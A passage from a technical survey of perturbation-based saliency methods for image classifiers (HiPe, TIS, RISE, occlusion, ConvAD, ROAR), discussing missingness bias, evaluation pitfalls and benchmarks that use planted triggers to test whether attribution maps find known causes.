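For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, HiPe begins with 49 squares, each 56 pixels wide and overlapping its neighbours by half. It fills each square in turn with the square's own average colour, runs the classifier and adds any drop in the target score to the map at that position. It then halves the width of the squares and tests only those in areas where the map reaches a threshold halfway between its lowest and highest values. If the values range from 0 to 0.8, for example, the threshold is 0.4. HiPe repeats this process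 until the squares reach a minimum size or no area reaches the threshold.

Testing every square at widths of 56, 28 and 14 pixels would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 runs. When the evidence is concentrated in one place, HiPe skips most of the smaller squares. Cooper and colleagues chose the halfway point over the average because one very strong area sharply raises the halfway point, which narrows the search quickly. For the same reason, HiPe may never examine a weaker cue in detail if a much stronger one exists elsewhere.

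HiPe took 0.94 seconds per map for COCO photographs on an RTX 2060 graphics card, compared with 25.87 seconds for RISE and 53.4 seconds for Extremal Perturbations. This supports the paper's claim that HiPe is more than 20 times faster than earlier black-box methods.

The quality of the maps was mixed. Cooper and colleagues report the following results for ResNet50.

| Test | HiPe | RISE |
|---|---|---|
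| Pointing game, COCO (%) | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| Pointing game, VOC07 (%) | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Insertion, COCO (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Deletion, COCO (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.40 |

HiPe is better on insertion but worse on deletion and in the pointing game. It did beat Extremal Perturbations on the harder photographs in the pointing game, scoring 49.6% to 46.9% on COCO.

HiPe has the same weakness as ordinary occlusion because it hides one area at a time. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a microwave and an oven if removing them together changed the prediction more than removing them separately. In the two-dog image, every value on its map would be zero, as with occlusion. The threshold would then also be zero, so every square would pass it and HiPe would carry out all 1,235 runs.

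### Transformer Input Sampling: removing tokens

All the methods so far replace the pixels they hide, and the replacement can itself affect the classifier. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), Englebert's method for vision transformers, avoids this by leaving out parts of the image without replacing them.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. The standard model ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in 14 rows of 14. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds an extra token, called the class token, which it uses to make its prediction at the end.

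In each layer, self-attention lets every token collect information from all the tokens by taking a weighted average. The weights add up to 1, and the calculation works with any number of tokens. Suppose a token gives three others weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third is removed, the first two weights become 0.625 and 0.375, so nothing has to replace it. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so the network still has their patches' locations. A patch that is painted black instead of removed remains a token, and the other tokens can still draw information from it.

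TIS removes tokens just before the first transformer layer. It chooses which ones to keep as follows.

1. Run the transformer on the whole image and record the activations of every token in every layer. Each feature in each layer now has a list of 196 values, one per patch.
2. Group similar lists by K-means clustering, a standard method that represents each group by its average. This reduces the thousands of lists to 1,024.
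3. In each averaged list, keep the 98 patches with the highest values and drop the rest. This gives 1,024 masks, each showing exactly half of the image.
4. Run the transformer on the 98 tokens that each mask keeps, and record the probability of the target class.
5. Give each patch the average score of the masks that kept it, then enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, the value of patch i is

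S(i) = Σ scoreⱼ × Mᵢⱼ / Σ Mᵢⱼ, summed over the masks j

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if mask j keeps patch i and 0 if it drops it. This is close to the RISE formula, but TIS divides by the number of masks that actually kept the patch instead of the expected number. The correction is more important here than in RISE because masks made from activations can keep some patches much more often than others.

The runs also take less compute than those of RISE. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so halving the number of tokens cuts the comparisons to about a quarter. Englebert found that 128 masks were enough for good results and that using more than 1,024 added little.

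The choice of masks can greatly change the map. If we treat the four regions of the two-dog image as tokens and keep two at a time, the values depend on which pairs we try.

| Pairs tried | A (dog) | B (dog) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| A with B, C with D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Features that respond to dogs should respond to both dogs, and those that respond to background should respond to C and D. The masks would then resemble the second row and give a much clearer map than random pairs, which is an advantage of TIS and SISE when an image contains redundant evidence. But if the network's features group the patches as in the third row, the map shows no difference between dog and background.

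Englebert presents token removal as a way to avoid unnatural inputs. It avoids artificial colours and edges, but an input of 98 tokens is still unusual for a network trained on complete images, which normally sees all 196.

### How TIS compares with RISE

Englebert compared TIS with ten other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using two similar transformers, ViT and DeiT. RISE used 4,000 masks and TIS used 1,024. The insertion and deletion scores below use the average colour as the fill-in value.

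| Test | TIS, ViT | RISE, ViT | TIS, DeiT | RISE, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Pointing game | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.009 | 0.162 | 0.011 |

TIS beat RISE on insertion and deletion with all four fill-in values tested, but other methods beat TIS on some measures. Integrated gradients had better deletion scores than TIS on both networks. On DeiT, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, also had better deletion scores than TIS for three of the four fill-in values. In the pointing game on ViT, two methods that combine attention with gradients scored 0.846 and 0.855.

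A good deletion score does not always mean a better explanation. In a photograph of a jacamar, a kind of bird, integrated gradients removed pixels scattered across the image. The classifier's score for the bird fell quickly, although a person could still recognize it. TIS hid the bird itself, but the classifier's score took more steps to fall. The scattered pixels may have disrupted the network much as an adversarial pattern would.

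The deletion test also replaces pixels with fill-in values, which TIS was designed to avoid. A test that removed tokens instead would match TIS better but would also favour it over methods that work with pixels.

The sensitivity row shows how much a map changes when the image changes very slightly. RISE is far more stable than TIS, probably in part because its masks do not depend on the image, while a small change to the image can affect which patches TIS keeps. RISE maps also have high values everywhere, so a given change is smaller relative to the whole map.

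Englebert found that TIS maps can be misleading for a class to which the network gives a very low probability. One photograph was labeled "kite" (the bird), but the network gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The "bald eagle" map highlighted the bird, while the "kite" map highlighted the background. This could happen because the probabilities must add up to 1, so removing the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle" and leaves more for the other classes, including "kite". Using the raw class score instead made the map highlight the object, but it also made the maps for different classes less distinct from one another.

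TIS needs the network's internal activations, so it is not a black-box method. It also does not work directly on hierarchical transformers such as Swin, which arrange their tokens in a grid and merge neighbouring ones.

### Occlusion and RISE on newer networks

Many newer vision networks have such grids, so it matters how well the older methods work on them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. The networks were ResNet50, ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers or hybrids. RISE, occlusion and LIME ran on all eight. The two attention-based methods ran only on ViT-B/16, and the comparison did not include TIS.

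The table shows pointing game accuracy on four of the networks and the average time per map over all eight.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11.01 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

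Occlusion beat RISE on seven of the eight networks, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had found RISE better on insertion and deletion. Occlusion was also 16 times slower here, but with their settings it needs far fewer runs than RISE.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that slow perturbation methods bring little practical gain. Their pointing game results are weak evidence, because the target was a box around the object that covered 59% of the image on average, so even a random point scored about 0.61. They also measured how much of each map's total value fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM on Swin-B, which had a perfect pointing game score, scored 0.51 on this stricter test. They ran it only on gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family, so it can't be used to compare those methods with RISE or occlusion.

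The faithfulness results are less clear. One measure tested whether hiding random sets of 224 pixels lowered the classifier's score more when those pixels had higher values on the map. Every method scored close to zero, and a statistical test found no difference between them. This is not surprising, because hiding 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, usually changes little. On another measure, which hid pixels in steps of 448, RISE scored best on three of the eight networks, but the differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

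RISE was also the most stable method overall when the image changed slightly, as in Englebert's tests. Nishankar and colleagues point out that another stable method, attention rollout, produces nearly flat maps. RISE's maps were even flatter, so their low contrast may partly explain its stability.

The ranking of methods varied considerably between networks. In the pointing game, the average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean that every network ranked the methods in the same order. Between ResNet50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17, and Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 to 0.55. A method that works well on a convolutional network therefore needs testing again before anyone relies on it for a different kind of network.

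### A better start for the search

Other methods rank the regions of an image by adding them one at a time. A greedy search divides the image into 64 superpixels, finds the one that gives the highest score by itself, then the one that raises the score most when added to it, and so on. It scores 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets of regions, and each set can take two runs, one with the set visible and one with it hidden. It can also choose badly at the start, because two regions may be useful together but not separately.

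Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, propose two ways to find a good set of regions before the greedy search begins. CoPAIR joins neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests each group separately, and then tests pairs of the most promising ones. TRACE looks for the best set with exactly k regions:

1. Give every region the same chance of selection and draw many random sets of k regions.
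2. Run the classifier on each set and keep the highest-scoring sets.
3. Raise the chances of regions that appear often in these sets and lower the others.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best set found.

The target for each region's chance in step 3 is

target = (1 − λ) × share of the best sets that contain the region + λ × k / n

where n is the number of regions and λ is a small weight that keeps the search from settling too early. If a region appears in 80% of the best sets, with λ = 0.1, k = 16 and n = 64, its target is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.745. RISE draws all its masks from the same distribution, whereas TRACE uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

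On correctly classified photographs, starting the greedy search with TRACE raised its insertion score from 0.8431 to 0.8679 for CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on images and text. For ResNet-101, the score rose only from 0.8407 to 0.8478, while the number of runs fell from about 4,080 to 3,730. The deletion score got worse, from 0.1301 to 0.1420.

This trade-off makes sense because the main experiments scored a set only by how well it preserved the prediction. Like the preservation version of Extremal Perturbations, this score cannot distinguish a set with both dogs from a set with one dog and some background. Gu and colleagues describe a combined score that also rewards a set if hiding it lowers the prediction, which would favour the set with both dogs.

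RISE was one of the baselines in this study. Gu and colleagues report that the search methods scored much better than the other methods on CLIP ViT-L/14, even without the new starting sets. But a greedy search maximizes the score as it adds regions, which is almost exactly what the insertion test measures. Its lead on insertion is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than a lead on an independent test would be.

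They also used TRACE on models that answer questions about images. When a model answered a question about a photograph wrongly, they showed it only the regions in one TRACE mask. This corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The result shows that a small part of the image is usually enough for a correct answer, but not which part led the model to its original mistake.

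### P-TAME: a network that draws the map

P-TAME avoids the search once training is complete. Like Dabkowski and Gal, Ntrougkas and colleagues train a second network to produce the mask. Part of this network is an ordinary convolutional classifier, such as a small ResNet, which stays fixed during training. A small trainable module combines the classifier's feature maps into one saliency map for each class.

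During training, the program multiplies each image by the map for the predicted class and runs the classifier being explained on the result. It then adjusts the module to reduce

total = λ₁ × (−log of the predicted class's probability) + λ₂ × area + λ₃ × roughness

The first term is small when the masked image keeps the prediction, so this is the preservation game with the same kinds of penalty as Meaningful Perturbations. After training, the second network produces the maps for an image in a single pass.

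Ntrougkas and colleagues describe P-TAME as model-agnostic because it uses no feature maps from the classifier being explained. They trained it for VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 with the same procedure, and report that it matches or outperforms earlier methods. They say RISE works on any classifier, including newer transformers that many specialized methods cannot handle, but they consider perturbation methods too slow for uses such as real-time industrial inspection. P-TAME is less general than RISE in that learning from the first term by gradient descent requires passing gradients back through the classifier. It therefore could not be trained using a service that returns only scores.

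Cooper and colleagues object to explaining a classifier with a second trained network because that network is separate from the classifier. P-TAME partly answers this objection by testing every mask on the real classifier during training. But when the trained network explains a new image, the classifier isn't run on a masked version, so the map could be wrong without any sign of it. A user can check the map by masking the image with it and running the classifier once more.

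## How the maps change with what replaces the hidden pixels

When a map is checked by masking the image, the result applies to only one fill-in value. Another value could give a different score, and a method that uses it could produce a different map. Brunke, Agrawal and George tested how much this matters for RISE in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021). They worked at Volkswagen, and they note that black-box methods are useful to carmakers, who have to validate suppliers' classifiers without seeing the weights.

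### Repeating RISE with new random masks

The experiment used ResNet50 and photographs from the ImageNet validation set, with each map explaining the network's most probable class. Brunke and colleagues first checked whether RISE gives the same map twice. For each of 1,000 photographs they made three maps from independent sets of 32,768 masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used. They measured the difference between two maps as

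distance = √ Σ (S₁(pixel) − S₂(pixel))²

and counted a photograph as converged if the distances were below 2,000. Only 389 of the 1,000 photographs passed.

For one image that failed, which showed several goldfish, the three maps never came close to agreeing at a keep probability of 0.5. At 0.1 they came close, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that when half the image is visible, nearly every mask shows at least one goldfish, so the scores barely differ. The extra dog in the two-dog image had the same effect. The number of grid cells had no consistent effect. More cells made the maps less alike for a photograph of the class "Yorkshire terrier" and more alike for one of the class "pug".

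The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues chose 2,000 because it was the most common distance in their histogram, then confirmed by eye that it gave good results. But a threshold at the peak of a histogram always leaves many cases above it, and if the histogram has a long right tail, it leaves more than half.

The threshold of 2,000 may also be strict, since two maps could fail it and still highlight the same object. It cannot refer to maps scaled from 0 to 1, because two such maps of 224 by 224 pixels can differ by at most 224. If the values run from 0 to 255, a distance of 2,000 is a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, less than 4% of the range.

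### Changing the fill-in value

Using more masks reduces sampling noise but not the effect of the fill-in, which is present in every masked image. RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero. For ResNet50, the program first subtracts the average colour of the training images, so the hidden pixels take on that average, roughly a mid-grey, rather than black.

Brunke and colleagues compared this fill-in with black, grey, white and a blurred copy of the image. In a photograph of several people, the map made with one fill-in highlighted more of them than the map made with another. In a photograph of a bird, one map highlighted the left wing and another the feet. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers used 16,384 masks per map and left out photographs whose maps had not converged.

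They conclude that the available perturbation methods "should not be used in practice". Their data support a narrower conclusion. The repeated runs are a good reason not to rely on a single RISE map made with the default settings. The fill-in results show that a map can change, but they come from four example photographs, and they don't include a count of how often this happens. All the maps came from one network, and they made maps with only one perturbation method, RISE, although their conclusion covers the others too.

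A region that stays highlighted across several fill-ins and several sets of masks is better evidence of what drives the prediction than a region highlighted on one map, and the experiment doesn't rule out this approach. Brunke and colleagues object that the extra runs take a lot of computation and can leave a user with several converged maps and no rule for choosing between them.

In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) measured the effect of the fill-in over more images. They used three convolutional networks and four fill-in values, and looked for small sets of pixels that were enough to keep a prediction. The sets found with different fill-ins had average overlaps between 0.56 and 0.78, where 1 means identical, so changing the fill-in usually moved part of the explanation but left much of it in place.

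### When the hole lowers the score

A classifier learns from whole photographs, so an image with a black square in it is out-of-distribution, and the classifier's output for it may be unreliable. If the score falls, the cause could be the missing object or the black square itself.

If black replaces the hidden pixels in a photo of a black cat on a white sofa, hiding a small square in the middle of the cat changes hardly any pixels. The score stays the same, so the map gives that part of the cat a value near zero, even if the classifier relied on it. Hiding a square of the same size on the sofa adds a dark shape with sharp corners. If this shape lowers the score, the map highlights the sofa.

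In the two-dog image, a strong effect of this kind could keep the dogs from showing up on the map at all. Suppose the classifier labels the image a crossword puzzle whenever two or more regions are black. The score for "dog" is then 0.1, whichever regions are still visible. With at most one region black, the score is 0.9. Each region is visible in eight of the 16 masks, and four of those eight hide at most one region. RISE would therefore give all four regions a value of 0.5, and the map would be flat.

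In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this distortion missingness bias. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first, so lost evidence was probably not the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

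The same study tested a small vision transformer and removed the tokens for hidden patches instead of painting over the patches. The transformer usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. Some of the advantage came from the transformer itself, which also did better than ResNet50 when patches were painted black. Removing the tokens worked even better, so *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends transformers for attribution studies.

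Missingness bias can distort tests of what a classifier relies on, such as whether it uses people to recognise the objects around them. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and compared the other objects that each network detected before and after. ResNet50's detections changed more than the transformer's. A researcher who tested only ResNet50 could have concluded that it relied on people more than it did.

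Transformers are not immune if the patches stay in the input. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to detect tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its prediction could change from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. They measure the bias by comparing the share of predictions that each class receives on masked and on clean images:

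bias = Σ masked share × log(masked share / clean share), summed over classes

If the predictions are half "tumor" and half "healthy" on clean scans, but 10% "tumor" and 90% "healthy" on masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × log 0.2 + 0.9 × log 1.8, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is zero when the masked and clean scans have the same shares. Masking can still cause errors in that case, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

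It is unclear how much of this applies to RISE. Its masks have soft edges and cells 32 pixels wide, so they look less like a crossword than small black squares do. Jain and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker with very large patches.

### Deletion and insertion scores have the same problem

The deletion test also blacks out pixels. With the faulty classifier in the two-dog example, the dog score falls when the second region is blacked out, whichever region it is. Every ranking therefore gets a deletion score of 0.40, so the test no longer separates good maps from bad ones. Even the ranking that puts both background regions first gets 0.40, whereas it scored 0.80 with the original classifier.

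Jain and colleagues found much the same for ResNet50. They removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. ResNet50's own maps did no better than maps from a second ResNet50 trained with a different random seed, maps made for the transformer, or random rankings. When they removed patches from the transformer's input by dropping tokens, the transformer's own maps were clearly the best. A version of Meaningful Perturbations that filled hidden pixels with black and used a 14-by-14 grid also did no better than random on ResNet50.

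Jain and colleagues conclude that missingness bias makes these explanations indistinguishable from random ones. But the black patches also distort the test, so even a good map could look random. Their separate comparison of eight fill-in colours is stronger evidence against the LIME maps. For ResNet50, LIME's top-ranked patches with one colour matched those with another barely more than random choices would.

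The fill-in can even change which method scores better. Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM on a photograph of a flamingo, using scores that can be converted into deletion and insertion scores. When they removed the most important pixels first, RISE did better than Grad-CAM with blur but worse with the average colour. RISE also did worse with blur when they removed the least important pixels first. They point out that these scores are not adjusted for the classifier's confidence. A probability that starts at 0.9 can fall further than one that starts at 0.4, so confident predictions have more influence on the average.

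Perturbation methods may have an unfair advantage when the test hides pixels the same way they do. If black squares on a bright background lower the classifier's score, RISE with black fill-in marks the background as important. A deletion test with black then appears to confirm the map, but the black fill itself lowers the score in both cases.

It is unclear how much a method gains from using the same fill-in as the test. On the flamingo photograph, RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM even though the test used the same fill-in as RISE. In Englebert's tests, TIS, which uses no fill-in, scored better than RISE with all four fill-ins. Matching the test's fill-in therefore doesn't guarantee a better score than other methods, but a ranking of methods is more convincing if it holds for several fill-ins.

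### Retraining the network

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) propose a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which retrains the network on images with pixels removed so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on.

1. Make a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
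3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the maps.

When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced at random, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images still reached 63.53%. By this comparison, more than four fifths of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

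Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on three datasets and trained five networks on each altered dataset. Maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

The ROAR experiments included no perturbation methods. Applying ROAR to RISE would require a map for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, which would take just over a year at the speed measured on a Tesla T4.

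The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network may rely on different features from the original. Suppose that a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, and a faithful map highlights the water. If we remove the water from every image and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features a particular model used.

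Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. They therefore remove different fractions of the image and look for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last pixels with that information are removed. This defence is reasonable when accuracy falls, but it doesn't help the map of the water, because the hulls are never removed.

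ROAR also favours compact shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither choice contains any information about a classifier.

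In the same study, blurring the maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues argue that blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better score after blurring doesn't show that the map is better. But averaging can make a ranking more accurate by removing noise, without adding information, so the blurring result is weaker evidence against ROAR than the random rectangle.

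This preference for compact shapes probably helps Extremal Perturbations, whose masks are smooth. In a ROAR test on small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Extremal Perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method.

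### Blur, generated content and corrected outputs

Other remedies keep the original network and replace the hidden pixels with something less disruptive, most simply a blurred copy of the image. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced missingness bias in ResNet50 compared with solid colours, but didn't eliminate it. They could also still roughly tell what some completely blurred photographs showed, so blur leaves some information behind. Brunke and colleagues warn that the weak blurs in some earlier studies can leave the target score well above zero. A stronger blur hides more of the object but makes the hidden area look less like a photograph.

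A second network can fill the hidden area with realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues note that this network may need training for a particular classifier and can add artefacts. Chanchal and colleagues object that it introduces another black box. Even a perfect generator can make the map misleading. If a mask hides half a dog, the generator fills the gap with the missing half, so the classifier's score stays high. The map then gives that half a low value, whether or not the classifier used it.

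*GANMEX* generates fill-ins that belong to another class, which avoids restoring the object. In its ROAR tests, occlusion with these fill-ins did best overall. But the resulting map shows why the classifier chose one class over another, so it changes with the class chosen for comparison.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the masked image alone and correct the classifier's output instead. Their method, MCal, applies a linear formula to the raw class scores:

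corrected scores = W × scores + b

MCal fits the matrix W and the list b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the whole image. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it could be combined with RISE. On brain scans, the features that LIME ranked highest preserved the prediction better after the correction.

However, MCal is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it. If the tumor is covered, the target is still "tumor", so the correction partly learns to predict what the mask hides. MCal also has many values to fit when there are many classes, since W has a million entries for 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler version when there are too few examples to fit them all.

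### Activation-Deactivation

Chanchal and colleagues propose Activation-Deactivation, which switches off the activations that come from hidden pixels, so the user does not have to choose a fill-in colour. The version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, is meant to do what dropping tokens does for transformers.

A convolutional layer calculates each activation from a small window of positions in the layer before it. ConvAD sends the mask through the network alongside the image and calculates, for each window,

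visible share = number of visible positions / number of positions in the window

If the visible share is above a threshold τ, ConvAD keeps the activation and counts its position as visible in the next layer. Otherwise, it sets the activation to zero and marks the position as hidden. In a 3 by 3 window with three visible positions, the share is 0.33, so ConvAD keeps the activation if τ is 0 but not if τ is 0.5. ConvAD makes extra checks before and after layers that change the size of the grid.

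Chanchal and colleagues keep the weights the same and prove that the altered network gives exactly the original output when nothing is hidden. This partly answers the objection to ROAR, because the map still describes the original weights.

They tested ConvAD on three convolutional networks with 150 photographs from each of three datasets. For each photograph, they found a small set of pixels that was enough to produce the prediction, then pasted it onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They report that ConvAD's explanations were 30 to 40% more robust on average than those made with fill-in values. The explanations were also up to 22% better at producing the same prediction in a different network.

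Some of this gain may come from the size of the explanations. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that each explanation covered when the explanation had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. The explanations came from ReX, which searches for small sets of pixels that are enough to preserve the classification.

| Network | Zero fill-in | Average fill-in | ConvAD |
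|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 11.0% | 13.0% | 23.8% |
| RegNetY-12GF | 6.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% |

ConvAD's explanations contain more of the photograph, which should make them easier to recognise on a new background. Chanchal and colleagues use the same argument to discount the good results of a rival method with even larger explanations. But size cannot fully account for ConvAD's results, because two other fill-ins gave explanations almost as large on ResNet50, covering 20 to 22% of the photograph. When placed on photographs of other objects instead of plain backgrounds, ConvAD's explanations at the 90% level kept the prediction only about 20% of the time.

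ConvAD does not completely remove the influence of hidden pixels. All the tests used τ = 0, so an activation is kept if any position in its window is visible, and the hidden pixels in that window still affect it. With a mask of scattered pixels, almost every window may contain a visible position, so ConvAD would switch off very few activations.

Setting activations to zero inside the network is also a kind of fill-in. It may be less disruptive than a black square because many convolutional networks already add zeros around the edges of each layer. But a patch of zeros in the middle is still unlike anything in training.

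Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD with ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not with RISE. Using ConvAD with RISE would require converting RISE's soft masks to binary ones. RISE would also no longer be a black-box method, because ConvAD has to change the network's internal layers.

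## Tests in which the true cause of a prediction is known

Missingness bias makes it risky to judge a saliency map by hiding more pixels, and looking at the map isn't a reliable test either. Someone who sees a bird highlighted in a photograph can't tell whether the classifier used it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, even though the edge detector has no access to the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird may accept the bird's outline as an explanation.

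Researchers therefore set up cases in which they know what causes the prediction. Some train a classifier to respond to a pattern they choose and check whether the saliency map marks that pattern. Others erase what a classifier has learned and check whether the map changes.

### A planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted triggers in a ResNet50 by continuing its training on data in which a few images had a small picture pasted in and a false label. Afterwards, the network classified any image with a smiley-face emoji pasted in as a bullfrog, and any image with a picture of a clownfish pasted in as an albatross. Two other triggers each worked on only one class of image. A green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, and a strawberry made it classify a red wolf as a goose.

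The triggers were 64 by 64 pixels, in images of 224 by 224. Casper and colleagues blurred their edges so that the network could not learn to detect a sharp border instead. Each trigger made the network misclassify at least 85% of the images the trigger was meant to work on, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

They then made maps for 100 images containing triggers, using 16 methods from Captum, a library for PyTorch. The correct map has the value 1 inside the trigger's outline and 0 everywhere else. The error of a saliency map S is its distance from the correct map G:

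distance = Σ |S(pixel) − G(pixel)|, summed over all pixels

For comparison, they also scored an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but most lost to the blank map almost every time. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map. A blog post by one of the researchers, *EIS IV: A Spotlight on Feature Attribution/Saliency*, makes the stronger claim that occlusion consistently beat the blank map and all the other methods almost always lost to it.

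The six perturbation methods in the test were occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation and feature permutation. The test did not include RISE or Extremal Perturbations, so the results don't show how well either would have done.

### How a good map can lose to a blank one

Casper and colleagues point out that a map can be informative even if it scores worse than the blank map, because it can draw a person's attention to the trigger without matching it exactly. But they don't consider the blank map a strong baseline, since a map that highlighted only one pixel of the trigger would score better.

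The trigger covers 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels. The table compares four possible maps to show how much the distance depends on the background, and also gives each map's correlation with the correct map.

| Map | Distance (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| blank | 4,096 | undefined |
| one trigger pixel at 1, the rest at 0 | 4,095 | 0.01 |
| half the trigger at 1, the rest at 0 | 2,048 | 0.69 |
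| whole trigger at 1, the rest at 0.1 | 4,608 | 1.00 |

The last map outlines the trigger perfectly, but its faint background makes it score worse than the blank map. Any map that averages more than about 0.09 outside the trigger will score worse than the blank one, however well it marks the trigger. RISE gives high values to background, so it would probably score badly on this measure unless someone rescaled its maps first.

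In a later version of the paper, retitled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues replaced the distance with the correlation, which ignores a uniform background, and added a second network, VGG19. Occlusion was again the best method and the only one that consistently beat the edge detector. Feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME, Shapley value sampling and the plain gradient were slightly better than the edge detector on average. In total, five of the six perturbation methods and one of the ten gradient methods beat it on average.

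These images suit occlusion because each contains only one copy of a compact cue, unlike the two-dog image. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large features and sets of features. They also say that planting a trigger tends to create a strong association, which may be easier to find than an ordinary fault.

The triggers that work on only one class raise a different problem. The network predicts "orangutan" when an image contains both a star and a wallet, so hiding either one should remove that prediction. A faithful map would mark both, but the correct map in this test includes only the star, so a method could score lower for also marking the wallet.

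### Randomising the weights

The weight-randomisation test, which Fong and colleagues applied to Extremal Perturbations, can be run without knowing the correct map. In the original experiments, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. At each stage they made new maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

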